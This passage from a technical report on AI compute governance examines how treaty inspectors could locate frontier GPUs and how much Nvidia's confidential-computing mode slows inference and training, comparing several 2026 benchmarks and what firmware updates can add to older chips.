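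Finding that data centre takes inventories, inspections and intelligence work. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well such methods would work. It cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal which building it is in. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covered only 15 per cent of the chips, although it did not try to include smaller sites.

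Satellites can usually find a data centre with at least 10,000 H100s if nobody is hiding it, because it uses about 10 megawatts and needs large, distinctive cooling equipment. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling looks much like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 threshold is based on a single public study. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, but a government that actively concealed a site might hide a much larger one.

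How much hidden chips matter depends on the treaty's limit on training compute. At full speed, 10,000 hidden H100s would take about four months to reach 10²⁶ operations, and 1,000 would take more than three years. But Koopmanschap and Barten found treaty proposals with limits as low as 10²⁴ operations, which 1,000 H100s could reach in 12 days. Enforcing a limit that low would require finding clusters that satellites can easily miss.

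New chips are easier to control than existing ones. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced processors, so inspectors could record each accelerator at the factory and follow it to a monitored site. Owners would need to declare the chips already in use when a treaty begins, and these declarations would be checked against sales records, inspections and whistleblower tips.

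## Where the slowdown comes from

An inspector who wants signed reports from every declared GPU needs the owner to run those GPUs in CC mode, and the owner will ask how much this slows them down. Encryption adds much more overhead than attestation, though the two are often treated as one. Attestation is a short exchange of messages at start-up or perhaps once a day, while encryption continues for as long as the GPU works because CC mode protects all data entering or leaving it.

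### Attestation takes seconds

Few people have published timings for attestation. *EnclaveX* gives an average of 1.16 seconds over 100 runs for collecting and checking both reports on a server with an H200 and an Intel TDX processor. The conditions were favourable because the verifier ran on the same machine, with Intel's certificates already in a local cache, and skipped one of Intel's checks and any GPU measurements it didn't recognise. A normal check also involves several requests to Nvidia's online services. The cloud company io.net tells customers to allow about 30 seconds in its guide, *Confidential Compute Attestation Overview*.

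Even if the GPU did nothing else during those 30 seconds, a daily check would take up 0.03 per cent of its time and an hourly check 0.8 per cent. Nvidia says that attestation adds no delay to individual requests once a model is running. An inspector could therefore ask for reports quite often without slowing the GPU much, although software that also hashes the data and the model, such as PAL\*M, adds further work.

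The main benchmarks exclude attestation, so the slowdowns they report come from CC mode itself. Asad and Grunseid (2026) state this exclusion in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, and the other studies below compare machines that are already running.

### Arithmetic is almost unaffected

In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) multiplied large matrices on a B300 with CC mode off and on. Turning CC mode on reduced the speed from 1,574 to 1,570 trillion operations a second, or by 0.2 per cent. A chain of 96,000 multiplications that never had to contact the main processor took 7.03 seconds with CC mode off and 7.04 with it on. In a test of the GPU's own memory, the result fell by about 9 per cent, which the paper does not explain. Encryption is an unlikely cause, since CC mode very probably leaves HBM unencrypted on this chip. Asad and Grunseid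 found that a B200 in CC mode reserves 700 megabytes of memory, a small part of the total, and draws no extra power.

The slowdown therefore comes from communication, but researchers have changed their minds about which part of it matters most. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, blamed the transfer of data between the processor and the GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) added the delay in starting each operation. In 2026 several teams timed each type of crossing separately, including Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*:

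| Crossing | GPU | CC mode off | CC mode on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start one GPU operation | B200 | 3.45 µs | 15.7 µs | Asad and Grunseid |
| Start one GPU operation | B300 | 7.4 µs | 26 µs | Verma and Drean |
| Large copy, processor to GPU | B300 | 55.5 GB/s | 11.3 GB/s | Yin and Wang |
| Large copy, processor to GPU | H200 | 55.3 GB/s | 10.0 GB/s | Yin and Wang |
| Small exchange between GPUs | B300 | Baseline | 10–15 µs longer | Verma and Drean |
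| Large transfer between GPUs | B300 | Baseline | 89% of the bandwidth | Verma and Drean |

A microsecond (µs) is a millionth of a second. "CC mode on" here also means the virtual machine runs under Intel TDX. Most of the B300 results come from single runs, so differences of a few per cent mean little. The three pairs of researchers work at Confidential.ai, Tinfoil and Phala. All three companies have a commercial interest in confidential computing, but the researchers also published results that make it look slow.

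### Starting each operation

The main processor may have to launch hundreds or thousands of kernels on the GPU for a single step of training or text generation. On a B200, each launch takes about 12 microseconds longer in CC mode. Waiting for the GPU to finish takes almost no longer, 1.67 microseconds instead of 1.62.

The B200 and B300 figures come from different tests, so they do not show which chip is slower. Verma and Drean ran the same test on Hopper and the B300, and found that protection roughly doubled the launch time on Hopper and increased it to 3.5 times on the B300. They also found that the overhead doubled when they went from one Blackwell GPU to several, which did not happen on Hopper. Asad and Grunseid similarly measured about 31 microseconds per launch on a B200 in a protected group of eight. Neither team could explain the increase.

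The cause of the delay is uncertain. Asad and Grunseid attribute it to encrypted commands going to the GSP, the processor that manages the GPU. But Gu and colleagues found that the GSP communicates only with the part of Nvidia's driver that runs in the operating system's kernel, while CUDA's closed-source software appears to handle launches through other engines. Verma and Drean observed that most of the extra time went on preparation before encryption began. If they are right, faster encryption circuits would help little, but Nvidia might be able to shorten the delay by changing its driver.

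### One CUDA graph instead of 181 launches

Programmers can avoid most of this cost with a CUDA graph. The program records a fixed sequence of GPU operations once, and afterwards the processor replays the whole sequence with a single command. Asad and Grunseid measured the benefit on a B200 with a small test program that imitates one step of text generation. It has 36 layers of five matrix multiplications each and one final multiplication, so it needs 181 launches:

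| How the processor starts the work | CC mode off | CC mode on | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 separate launches | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 2.41 times |
| One CUDA graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 1.04 times |

The arithmetic is the same in both rows, which is good evidence that the launches cause nearly all of the slowdown. But a delay of 12 microseconds per launch is too small to explain all of it. Protection adds 3,714 microseconds to the first row, and 181 launches at 12 microseconds each add only 2,172, or 58 per cent of that. The true share may be lower, because a processor can normally launch the next operation while the GPU is busy with the last one, which hides some of the delay.

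The eight-GPU figure of 31 microseconds per launch fits better, since 181 launches would take 5,611 microseconds, not far from the 6,358 measured. However, Asad and Grunseid list the program as a single-GPU test and do not discuss the discrepancy. They say that 12 microseconds is a minimum, so using it to estimate the cost for another program gives a lower bound.

Real programs rarely fit into one graph. The popular serving program vLLM splits its graph at every attention layer, where the model relates each token to the others, and still makes about 185 launches per step. Verma and Drean found that running vLLM without graphs added another 25 to 35 percentage points to the slowdown.

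### Copying through the bounce buffer

Data reach the GPU in encrypted form through the shared bounce buffer. The GPU's copy engines have AES circuits, but the main processor does its encryption in software. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes a second for large copies to a B200, with encryption taking up 77 per cent of one processor core. When they used 16 threads instead of one, the speed fell from 10.2 to 5.4 gigabytes a second. They concluded that Nvidia's software encrypts on only one core for each GPU.

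Yin and Wang got round this limit by using several CUDA contexts at once (a context is a program's session with the GPU). The limit seems to apply to each context separately. On an RTX PRO 6000, going from one context to 24 raised the speed from about 5 to 35 gigabytes a second. On a B300, running several processes at once reached 34 gigabytes a second, or 62 per cent of the unprotected speed.

Yin and Wang also tested whether encryption was the bottleneck. Disabling the processor's AES instructions cut two-way traffic from 40.4 to 5.5 gigabytes a second, but disabling only the widest and fastest versions reduced it by only 3.4 per cent. The hardware support is therefore essential, but making it faster would gain little. They think the bottleneck is the small number of protected channels that each context can use, though they inferred this from timings and could not observe the channels directly.

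Small copies, by contrast, are inefficient mainly because of overhead other than encryption. Based on Asad and Grunseid's figures, a 4-kilobyte copy takes about 30 microseconds, of which encryption accounts for only about three. A 64-megabyte copy takes about 7 milliseconds, most of it spent on encryption. Combining many small copies into one large one therefore saves a lot of time.

Programmers usually speed up copies to the GPU by "pinning" memory, which means locking it in place so that the GPU can fetch data from it directly. CC mode also makes these copies slower than copies from ordinary memory. Verma and Drean found that it cut the speed of copies to a B300 from 55.7 gigabytes a second to between 4 and 11 for pinned memory, but only from 19.2 to 15.0 for ordinary memory.

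This slowdown matters mostly when a model loads, because the weights stay on the GPU afterward. Yin and Wang loaded a 59-gibibyte model onto a B300 in 287 seconds with vLLM's default method and in 8.4 seconds with a loader that kept eight contexts ready. Both runs used CC mode, so the 34-fold difference, which they describe as a slowdown, shows how much a better loader helps and not how much protection slows loading. At 11 gigabytes a second, the copying alone should take less than six seconds.

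### When a tiny copy holds up the GPU

After each step of text generation, the GPU sends the new tokens back to the main processor, where a scheduler prepares the next step. The tokens take up very little space, and the scheduler normally requests an asynchronous copy so that it can keep launching work during the transfer. In CC mode, the same request blocks the scheduler until the copy is complete. The GPU finishes its current step and then sits idle until the scheduler launches the next one.

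Asad and Grunseid saw this with Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on a B200 serving 64 requests at once. CC mode reduced the share of time that the GPU was busy from 74 to 57 per cent and lengthened each step from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds. Output fell by 39 per cent. Power draw also fell, from 687 to 543 watts, as expected when a GPU is idle more of the time.

Spreading the copies over several parallel queues does not help in CC mode. Yin and Wang sent very small copies from a B300 through one queue and then through 16. Without protection, the time per copy fell from 17 to 13 microseconds, but in CC mode it fell only from 40 to 39.

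One remedy is to give the copy to a separate worker thread, which waits in place of the scheduler. With this change, Asad and Grunseid cut the time per step from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without protection. A simpler remedy is to turn off scheduling that depends on overlap. In Yin and Wang's tests on a B300 running vLLM, this raised output in CC mode from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second, compared with 4,522 for the best unprotected setting. With overlap off in both modes, protection reduced output by only about 1 per cent.

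Blocked copies also complicate one of Asad and Grunseid's main results. In a test of vLLM on a B200, CC mode lengthened each step from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. They first attribute the whole increase to 185 launches at 12 microseconds each, which comes to about the right total. Later they cite the same slowdown as typical of software that lacks the worker thread. Launch overhead and blocked copies probably both contribute, so the close match with the launch count may be partly a coincidence.

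### Exchanges between GPUs

GPUs that share a model exchange partial results many times in every step. Verma and Drean found that CC mode adds 10 to 15 microseconds to each small exchange between B300s. It adds 9 to 13 microseconds on H200s, even though Hopper GPUs do not encrypt NVLink traffic, so encrypting that traffic can't be the main cause of the delay. Verma and Drean suspect a fixed set-up overhead in Nvidia's closed firmware, which would be hard to remove with software outside the GPU.

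The delay matters most for small messages. Yin and Wang measured 510 gigabytes a second between two B300s in the same confidential virtual machine. At that speed a one-megabyte message takes about 2 microseconds, so an extra 10 to 15 microseconds would make it several times slower. A one-gigabyte transfer takes about 2 milliseconds, so the delay hardly affects it. An 11 per cent loss of bandwidth matters more, adding about 0.2 milliseconds.

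Asad and Grunseid found bandwidth losses of 11 to 18 per cent on B200s, depending on which part of the GPU moved the data. They report a loss of about 10 per cent for all-reduce, but their measurements, 185 gigabytes a second without protection and 156 with it, give 16 per cent. The discrepancy matters for training, which uses all-reduce heavily (see "How much does protection slow training?").

On Blackwell, CC mode also stops the NVSwitch chips from adding up partial results, which normally saves the GPUs both traffic and arithmetic. The switches are outside the trusted boundary in this mode and cannot work on unencrypted data, so the GPUs have to do the additions.

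Splitting a model across fewer GPUs reduces the number of exchanges between them. Verma and Drean found that the large model Kimi K2.6, serving a single request on B300s, kept 59 per cent of its unprotected output when split across four GPUs and 46 per cent when split across eight. With 128 requests at once, the figures rose to 73 and 68 per cent because each exchange carried results for more requests.

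### How much better software recovers

The same GPU can lose more than a third of its output or almost none, depending on the software. Published results for inference therefore vary widely:

| Study | Hardware and software | Output lost in CC mode |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | One H100 or H200, vLLM | Up to 9% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | One H100 | 15% and 17% for two models |
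| Yin and Wang | One B300, vLLM | 1–28% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, SGLang without patches | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, SGLang with patches | Under 1% in most tests of load |
| Nvidia | B300 server, SGLang with patches | 1–7.5% |

SGLang is another program for serving models. The main patch adds the worker thread described above. Another patch makes the software use a different clock to time kernels. Serving software often tries several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest, but CC mode disables the timers it normally uses because they could leak information about protected work.

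Asad and Grunseid's two results are not perfectly comparable, because the unpatched test used a model with 8 billion parameters and the patched one a model with 72 billion. A larger model does more arithmetic in each step, so any fixed delay is a smaller share of the total time. The patches still account for most of the improvement, since the worker thread alone nearly restored the normal time per step. With long prompts and long answers, however, the patched server still lost up to 6.5 per cent of its performance.

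Wang and colleagues report larger losses than the table shows, 17.7 and 21.1 per cent, because they divide the difference by the protected output instead of the unprotected one. They did not measure what the hardware was doing, so their results cannot show which crossing caused the slowdown. *EnclaveX* reports that the time between tokens rose by 35 to 74 per cent on an H200, whereas Zhu and colleagues found a rise of at most about 10 per cent on the same type of GPU. The newer test used faster serving software, which may have made the fixed delays more noticeable.

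Faster chips also lose a larger share of their output to CC mode. In Yin and Wang's tests, the same kind of workload lost about 10 per cent on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26 per cent on the much faster B300, although the two tests used different versions of vLLM. If Nvidia keeps making the arithmetic faster without reducing the delay at each crossing, that share will keep growing. The direct link encryption planned for Blackwell should reduce the time spent copying, but it would not change the exchanges between GPUs.

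## How much does protection slow training?

On a single server with eight GPUs, CC mode makes full training take roughly 11 to 27 per cent longer, according to the two teams that have measured it on real hardware. An earlier study found that one model took more than 40 times as long, but that study had to imitate the encryption in software. Nobody appears to have published a measurement for a run spread across many servers, which is how developers train their largest models. Nvidia advertises up to 98 per cent of normal performance, but that figure comes only from inference tests.

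### A slowdown of 41.6 times, in emulation

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, studied the simplest arrangement, in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model. Nvidia had not at the time released drivers that let several GPUs work inside one confidential virtual machine, so they wrote their own GPU programs to encrypt and authenticate the gradients and added these to ordinary multi-GPU training.

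On four GPUs, an iteration took 3.29 times as long for ResNet-50, a small image-recognition model, and about 42 times as long for the two GPT-2 language models tested (41.6 times for the larger, GPT-2 XL). The reported average across all six models is 8.68 times. A plain average that included two values of about 42 would exceed 14, so this is probably a geometric mean, which gives extreme values less weight. On eight GPUs, GPT-2 XL took 81.8 times as long, and security work accounted for 98.8 per cent of each iteration's time.

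The slowdown grows with the number of times each GPU has to encrypt or decrypt something. Lee and colleagues count these operations for an all-reduce around a ring of n GPUs:

1. Each GPU divides its gradient into n pieces.
2. For n − 1 steps, each GPU sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values to it. Each GPU then holds the complete sum for one piece.
3. For another n − 1 steps, the GPUs pass the completed pieces around the ring until all of them have every piece.
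4. At each of these 2(n − 1) steps, a GPU encrypts the piece it sends and decrypts the piece it receives. It also creates or checks an authentication tag each time.

One all-reduce therefore costs each GPU 2 × 2(n − 1) = 4(n − 1) cryptographic operations. PyTorch doesn't wait for the whole gradient before starting an exchange. It collects gradient values in "buckets" and starts an all-reduce whenever a bucket is full, while the GPU is still calculating the rest. If an iteration needs k all-reduces, the total is

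4k(n − 1).

ResNet-50 needs five all-reduces, so on four GPUs the total is 4 × 5 × 3 = 60. GPT-2 XL needs 142, so its total is 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704. Without encryption, frequent small exchanges work well because they overlap with the arithmetic. Lee and colleagues found that the exchanges took up at most 2.6 per cent of GPT-2 XL's iteration time.

Going from two GPUs to four triples the number of operations, and it tripled the measured overhead. But the pieces get smaller as the ring grows, so the amount of data each GPU sends rises by only half. The emulated encryption must therefore have had a large fixed overhead per operation. Lee and colleagues confirmed this by using larger buckets. Making each exchange about ten times larger, from 44 to 430 megabytes, raised its security overhead by only 60 per cent. On two GPUs, GPT-2 XL with the larger buckets took 1.62 times as long to train as it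 did without protection, and on four it took 3.03 times as long. Performance worsened again with even larger buckets. Arranging the GPUs in a tree instead of a ring did not help either, because the GPUs in the middle of the tree had to do most of the encryption.

Protection slowed sharded training much less. In this method, each GPU stores only part of the model and fetches the other parts when it needs them. With sharding, GPT-2 XL needed five exchanges per iteration, and protection made training on two GPUs only 21 per cent slower. Developers need a method like this for any model too large for one GPU, so this result is more relevant to large training runs than the 41.6-fold slowdown. Lee and colleagues did not report this slowdown for more than two GPUs.

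The largest slowdowns are a poor guide to Nvidia's current hardware. The emulated encryption ran on the GPU's computing cores, which are badly suited to calculating authentication tags because much of that work has to happen in sequence. Blackwell has dedicated encryption circuits on NVLink, and Hopper's eight-GPU mode, which Nvidia supports from driver version 570, doesn't encrypt NVLink at all. The GPT-2 models also left so little spare memory that each GPU processed only one training example per iteration. The gradient is the same size whether a GPU processes one example or a hundred, so the GPUs did very little arithmetic relative to the time they spent exchanging gradients.

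Lee and colleagues checked their emulation against a real H100 in CC mode. Emulated running times were within 16 per cent of the real ones for image models and differed by 1.3 per cent on average for language models. But they used only one GPU, so the check did not test the exchanges between GPUs that caused nearly all of the slowdown.

### Measurements on eight GPUs

By 2026 researchers could measure the real thing. Asad and Grunseid report how much longer each step took, while Verma and Drean report how much throughput fell. The two measures differ, because a job that loses a share q of its throughput takes 1/(1 − q) times as long. A 20 per cent loss of throughput, for example, makes a job 25 per cent longer. The table gives both:

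| Team | Work | GPUs | Extra time | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion parameters | 8 B200s | 11% | 10% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Dense model, 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 8 B200s | 13% | 12% |
| Asad and Grunseid | The same dense model, 8-bit | 8 B200s | 24% | 19% |
| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | 8 H200s | 22% | 18% |
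| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | 8 B300s | 27% | 21% |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 8 B300s | 42% | 30% |
| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 8 H200s | 48% | 32% |

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights of a trained model. LoRA keeps those weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

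Asad and Grunseid summarise the training slowdown as "10 to 13%", which omits the 24 per cent slowdown they measured with 8-bit arithmetic (FP8). That result would matter because many developers use FP8, which the chips can do about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. Without protection, the FP8 training step took 14.5 seconds and the 16-bit step took 13.95. Protection added 3.5 seconds to the FP8 step and 1.85 seconds to the 16-bit step. These measurements don't fit the paper's explanation that FP8 shortens the step, so traffic between GPUs takes up a larger share of it.

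Something else in the FP8 software must therefore run slower in CC mode. One possible cause is that GPUs exchange many small messages to share the largest values, which FP8 training tracks so that it can scale numbers into a narrow range. Because FP8 saves no time in this set-up to begin with, the result is a poor estimate of how much CC mode would slow a well-tuned FP8 run, but it is a reason to test FP8 before relying on the 13 per cent figure.

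Asad and Grunseid's own bandwidth test casts doubt on their further claim that the whole training slowdown comes from encrypted traffic between GPUs, a limit they say software cannot remove. The test showed a 16 per cent drop in all-reduce speed, so the same exchange takes about 19 per cent longer. For that to make the whole step 13 per cent longer, exchanges would have to fill about 70 per cent of an unprotected step. But the arithmetic alone probably took around 40 per cent, judging by how fast a similar chip, the B300, multiplies large matrices. Slower launches, or the fixed delay on each exchange, probably account for some of the remaining slowdown, and better software might reduce that part.

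### Why the two teams' results differ

Asad and Grunseid trained with Megatron, which Nvidia designed for large training runs, while Verma and Drean used ready-made recipes in NeMo AutoModel, another Nvidia framework. Verma and Drean attribute their slowdown mainly to work other than the arithmetic itself, such as launching operations and coordinating the GPUs. A framework that divides a training step into more small operations would lose more time this way, but neither team tested this by running the same model in both frameworks.

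The workloads also differed. Verma and Drean's Llama recipes use SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions about short passages. Short examples may require less arithmetic per step, so the fixed delays would take up a larger share of the time.

The LoRA results offer a rough test of this explanation. LoRA does not need gradients for the frozen weights, which saves about a third of the arithmetic, but the processor still organises most of the same work. If protection adds the same number of seconds to a LoRA step as to a full fine-tuning step, the percentage slowdowns for Llama imply that a LoRA step takes 63 per cent as long as a full one, close to the expected two-thirds. The figure for Gemma is 46 per cent, so something else probably contributed to Gemma's result.

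Both teams compared a confidential virtual machine with an ordinary one on the same hardware. Their results therefore include the slowdown from both Intel TDX and the GPU's CC mode, whereas Lee and colleagues added only the encryption of data in transit. An owner who now trains without virtual machines might lose a little more speed by switching to them, and neither comparison would show that loss. Nvidia now lists a "Confidential Bare-Metal" option for AI companies with dedicated machines, but gives no training figures for it.

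It is harder to say whether protection slows Hopper or Blackwell more. Verma and Drean argue that Blackwell is at a disadvantage because CC mode stops its NVSwitch chips from adding up partial results, while Hopper's switches are inside the trusted boundary. But Nvidia (2025) lists the programming functions for this feature as unsupported in Hopper's eight-GPU mode too. Verma and Drean also trained Gemma on Hopper and Llama on Blackwell, so the gap between 18 and 21 per cent may be due to the models as much as the chips.

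A gap that small could also be chance, since Verma and Drean made only one training run in each mode and, in most cases, took the median speed over 80 to 100 steps. A single run can be misleading. One of Asad and Grunseid's early tests showed a 16 per cent loss on a workload that really loses 2 per cent, because earlier programs had left the GPU in a bad state. They restarted the machine before each later test, but they give no measure of variation for their training results either.

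Both teams work for companies that sell confidential computing and would benefit from a low figure. This makes Verma and Drean's higher losses more credible as evidence that protection can slow training substantially, though not more precise. For a developer with well-tuned software and 16-bit arithmetic, a 13 per cent loss is a reasonable estimate on one server. A team that runs standard recipes without tuning them can expect a loss nearer 25 per cent.

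### A 100-day run

A 13 per cent increase in step time would lengthen a training run that takes 100 days without protection to 113 days. To finish in 100 days, a developer with 10,000 GPUs would need about 11,300. At $30,000 each, the H100 price used earlier, the additional 1,300 would cost $39 million. The actual number of GPUs, and therefore the cost, would probably be somewhat higher, because adding GPUs also adds communication between them.

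The other results lead to quite different plans:

| Increase in step time | Length of a 100-day run | GPUs needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 11% (mixture-of-experts) | 111 days | 11,100 |
| 13% (dense, 16-bit) | 113 days | 11,300 |
| 27% (Llama, full fine-tuning) | 127 days | 12,700 |
| 203% (GPT-2 XL, emulated, larger buckets) | 303 days | 30,300 |

These figures exclude the time lost when GPUs stop and restart, which happens often in large training runs. Verma and Drean measured only steady running after a warm-up, and Asad and Grunseid left out start-up time. According to Nvidia's operations guide, a GPU in CC mode loses its session keys whenever its driver shuts down, and must then reset and wipe its memory before it can agree on new ones. The server may also have to pass attestation again. If each of the 466 interruptions in Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run had lasted five minutes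 longer, the run would have lost another 39 hours, or 3 per cent.

A treaty that required CC mode from every party would delay each one similarly. An export rule that required it only on American chips would make those chips about 12 per cent less productive for honest buyers, which would strengthen the industry's argument that controls send customers elsewhere. A location check that needs only an occasional signed reply would avoid most of this slowdown.

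### Training across many servers

All the measurements so far come from one server, but a run with 10,000 GPUs needs 1,250 eight-GPU servers. Ordinary clusters connect them with GPUDirect RDMA, which moves data directly between the network card and GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid found in June 2026 that CC mode still blocked this direct path on their B200s.

The gradients then have to take a longer route:

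1. The sending GPU encrypts the data and copies them to the bounce buffer.
2. The virtual machine decrypts them into its private memory.
3. It encrypts them again with a key that it shares with the other server, and the network card sends them.
4. The receiving virtual machine decrypts them.
5. It encrypts them once more for its own GPU and puts them in a bounce buffer.
6. The receiving GPU fetches and decrypts them.

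A single direct transfer thus becomes three encryptions and three decryptions, and four of these six operations run on the main processors. Lee and colleagues expect the processors' encryption to become the main bottleneck beyond eight GPUs, but they did not measure it. Asad and Grunseid also left transfers between servers out of their tests.

Their single-server results still allow a rough estimate. Suppose a developer trains the 41-billion-parameter dense model on many servers, each holding a full copy split across its eight GPUs. At two bytes per value, the gradient is 82 gigabytes, or about 10 gigabytes per GPU. In a large ring, each GPU sends and receives nearly twice its share, or about 20 gigabytes each way per step. A common 400-gigabit network card can carry 50 gigabytes a second in each direction, so the exchange would take 0.4 seconds. In an unprotected run, most of the exchange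 would happen while the GPUs were computing.

Data move through the bounce buffer at about 10 gigabytes a second, so the exchange would take at least 2 seconds, or about 4 if sending and receiving have to share one processor core, as Asad and Grunseid's tests suggest. If none of this overlapped with arithmetic, the protected step would grow from 15.8 seconds to between 18 and 20, compared with 13.95 without protection. The slowdown would then be roughly 28 to 43 per cent, instead of 13.

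The real slowdown could be larger or smaller than this estimate. It could be larger because the estimate ignores the time needed to encrypt data for the network, and a developer who splits one copy of the model across several servers would also have to send data between them in the middle of each step. It could be smaller because some overlap might be possible, and Yin and Wang's method of using several CUDA contexts at once might speed up the copying. A developer could also process more examples before each exchange, so that the servers exchange gradients less often. Nobody has yet run the experiment, so the 13 per cent figure is not a reliable guide to the slowdown in a frontier run.

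### What TDISP would change

TDISP (the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) and its companion standard, IDE, would let the virtual machine admit a device to the trusted boundary and stop using the bounce buffer.

For training across servers, admitting the GPU alone would speed up the copies to and from the virtual machine, but the network card would still be outside the boundary. Asad and Grunseid expect GPUDirect RDMA to become possible once a platform supports TDISP for both devices. It could then work like this:

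1. The virtual machine authenticates the GPU and the network card, and checks the firmware of both.
2. It locks their settings, so that the host cannot change them later, and admits both devices to the boundary.
3. The network card reads gradients directly from the GPU's memory, and IDE encrypts them on the PCIe link.
4. The card encrypts the data again before they leave the server, because IDE protects only the PCIe link.

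The main processors would no longer have to encrypt or copy the gradients, which would remove most of the overhead estimated above. But the network card would handle unencrypted gradients and so become another device that the developer or inspector has to trust. Its keys and firmware would need the same checks as the GPU's, and an owner with physical access would have another target to attack.

TDISP would not remove the whole slowdown within a server, because it would do little to reduce the delays on NVLink. In June 2026 Asad and Grunseid reported that the hardware and driver support that TDISP needs was not yet available for their B200 server.

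### Vera Rubin racks

Vera Rubin addresses part of the problem by protecting 72 GPUs as a single domain, which Nvidia calls the first rack-scale TEE. The GPUs, which would otherwise be split across nine eight-GPU servers, can exchange gradients without using the slower network between servers. On its product page, Nvidia promises "near-unencrypted performance" at this scale but gives no figures, and no outside team appears to have published a training benchmark for the rack.

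A large training run still needs many racks. One planned Japanese data centre, which Nvidia is working on with the company Noetra, will have 27,500 Rubin GPUs, enough to fill about 382 such racks. Data travel between racks over InfiniBand or Ethernet. Nvidia describes the protection as covering "the full rack-scale platform", which leaves unclear whether traffic between racks is protected.

The new racks may handle this traffic better. Nvidia says their network cards have encryption engines, and it advertises faster RDMA over its Ethernet equipment. But it has not published a test with both CC mode and RDMA between racks switched on. A developer planning a protected run on thousands of Rubin GPUs should ask for that test first, because a fast link inside the rack will not help much if gradients have to pass through the CPUs to leave it.

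## What can be added to chips already installed

Vera Rubin racks come with encrypted links and a protected main processor, but millions of older accelerators are already running, and their owners will keep many of them for years. Regulators and inspectors can add functions to those machines by updating firmware and software or by fitting equipment around the chips. Updates are much quicker than fitting equipment, but they can use only the circuits and secrets built in at the factory.

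### What an update cannot create

An older chip may lack a secret key. New firmware can generate one, but the manufacturer cannot tell whether the matching public key came from a GPU or from someone using a laptop to fake one. The H100 avoids this problem because Nvidia certifies its key at the factory. An inspector could enrol older chips in person and watch each one create its key, but the key would have to be stored in rewritable memory, where an owner could probably copy it more easily than a factory-installed key.

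Measured boot has a similar limit. The code that takes the first measurement has to be permanent, because anyone who could replace it could make it report whatever hash the verifier expected. Nvidia says its GPUs have authenticated their firmware since the V100, the A100's predecessor, but have only had measured boot since Hopper. A chip with only firmware authentication can refuse unsigned firmware, but it cannot prove to a remote party that it did so.

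If GPUs lack circuits for encrypting the traffic between them, firmware can use their ordinary computing cores instead, but Lee and colleagues' emulation showed that this can be slow.

A main processor can also lack the necessary circuits. According to a reply in the Nvidia forum thread *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, Nvidia fixed Grace's design before Arm had fully ratified CCA, Arm's standard for confidential computing. CCA depends on hardware that isolates memory, so an update cannot add CCA to a finished processor that lacks this hardware.

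A firmware update also cannot make a chip's package harder to open or probe. At most, it can make the chip repeat important checks several times, so that a brief electrical disturbance is less likely to defeat all of them.

### What an update can switch on

New firmware gave Nvidia's A100 a limited form of confidential computing. Nvidia's GPUs already protected films by keeping decoded video in a region of memory that most of the chip's engines could not copy elsewhere, and Nvidia's engineers realised that new firmware could use similar protections for confidential computing. In the resulting mode, Ampere Protected Memory, only the SEC2 processor could move data out of a protected region, and it encrypted the data first. Microsoft offered the mode to selected cloud customers in 2022, on virtual machines with up to four A100s. The mode kept the customer's data secret, but it did not hide the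 program or prevent the host from altering code and data. Hopper needed new hardware to add those protections, including copy engines that encrypt and a filter on the GPU's control registers.

Other functions are built into the chip but need later software to work. For example, customers could use Blackwell's NVLink encryption on eight B200s only after Nvidia released a suitable driver.

Nvidia can also change what a GPU measures. A later firmware release could add to the measurements the lowest firmware version that the chip will accept, which Petrie's licensing scheme needs. Measuring the workload would be harder. Petrie and Aarne cite a report that each Nvidia GPU contains 10 to 40 small programmable cores, and that those in the GSP can reach everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. Firmware on these cores could in principle record some of what the GPU does, or enforce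 licences. But auditors would have trouble checking what the firmware was doing, because both it and the chip are closed.

All these changes need Nvidia's cooperation, because its chips reject firmware the company has not signed. However, anyone can write software for the server's main processor. Petrie and Aarne reported in 2025 that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were using the keys in the processor and GPU to sign records of the code and data loaded for training. Such records can help an honest developer prove what it ran, but they do not prevent a dishonest one from running something else without recording it.

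### Support by generation

The table shows which functions each generation of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs has:

| | Ampere (A100) | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device key from the factory | Yes, according to Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes, judging by its support for attestation |
| CC mode | Partial, in a limited trial | Yes | Yes in eight-GPU servers; expected in 72-GPU racks | Yes |
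| Encrypted GPU links | None described | No, in eight-GPU mode | Yes, with a recent driver | Yes |
| Integrity check outside CC mode | No support in Fleet Intelligence | No; Fleet Intelligence only monitors | Yes | Yes |

Google's TPUs and Huawei's AI chips are separate designs, so Nvidia's updates and attestation service cannot cover them. A treaty would need a separate arrangement with each manufacturer.

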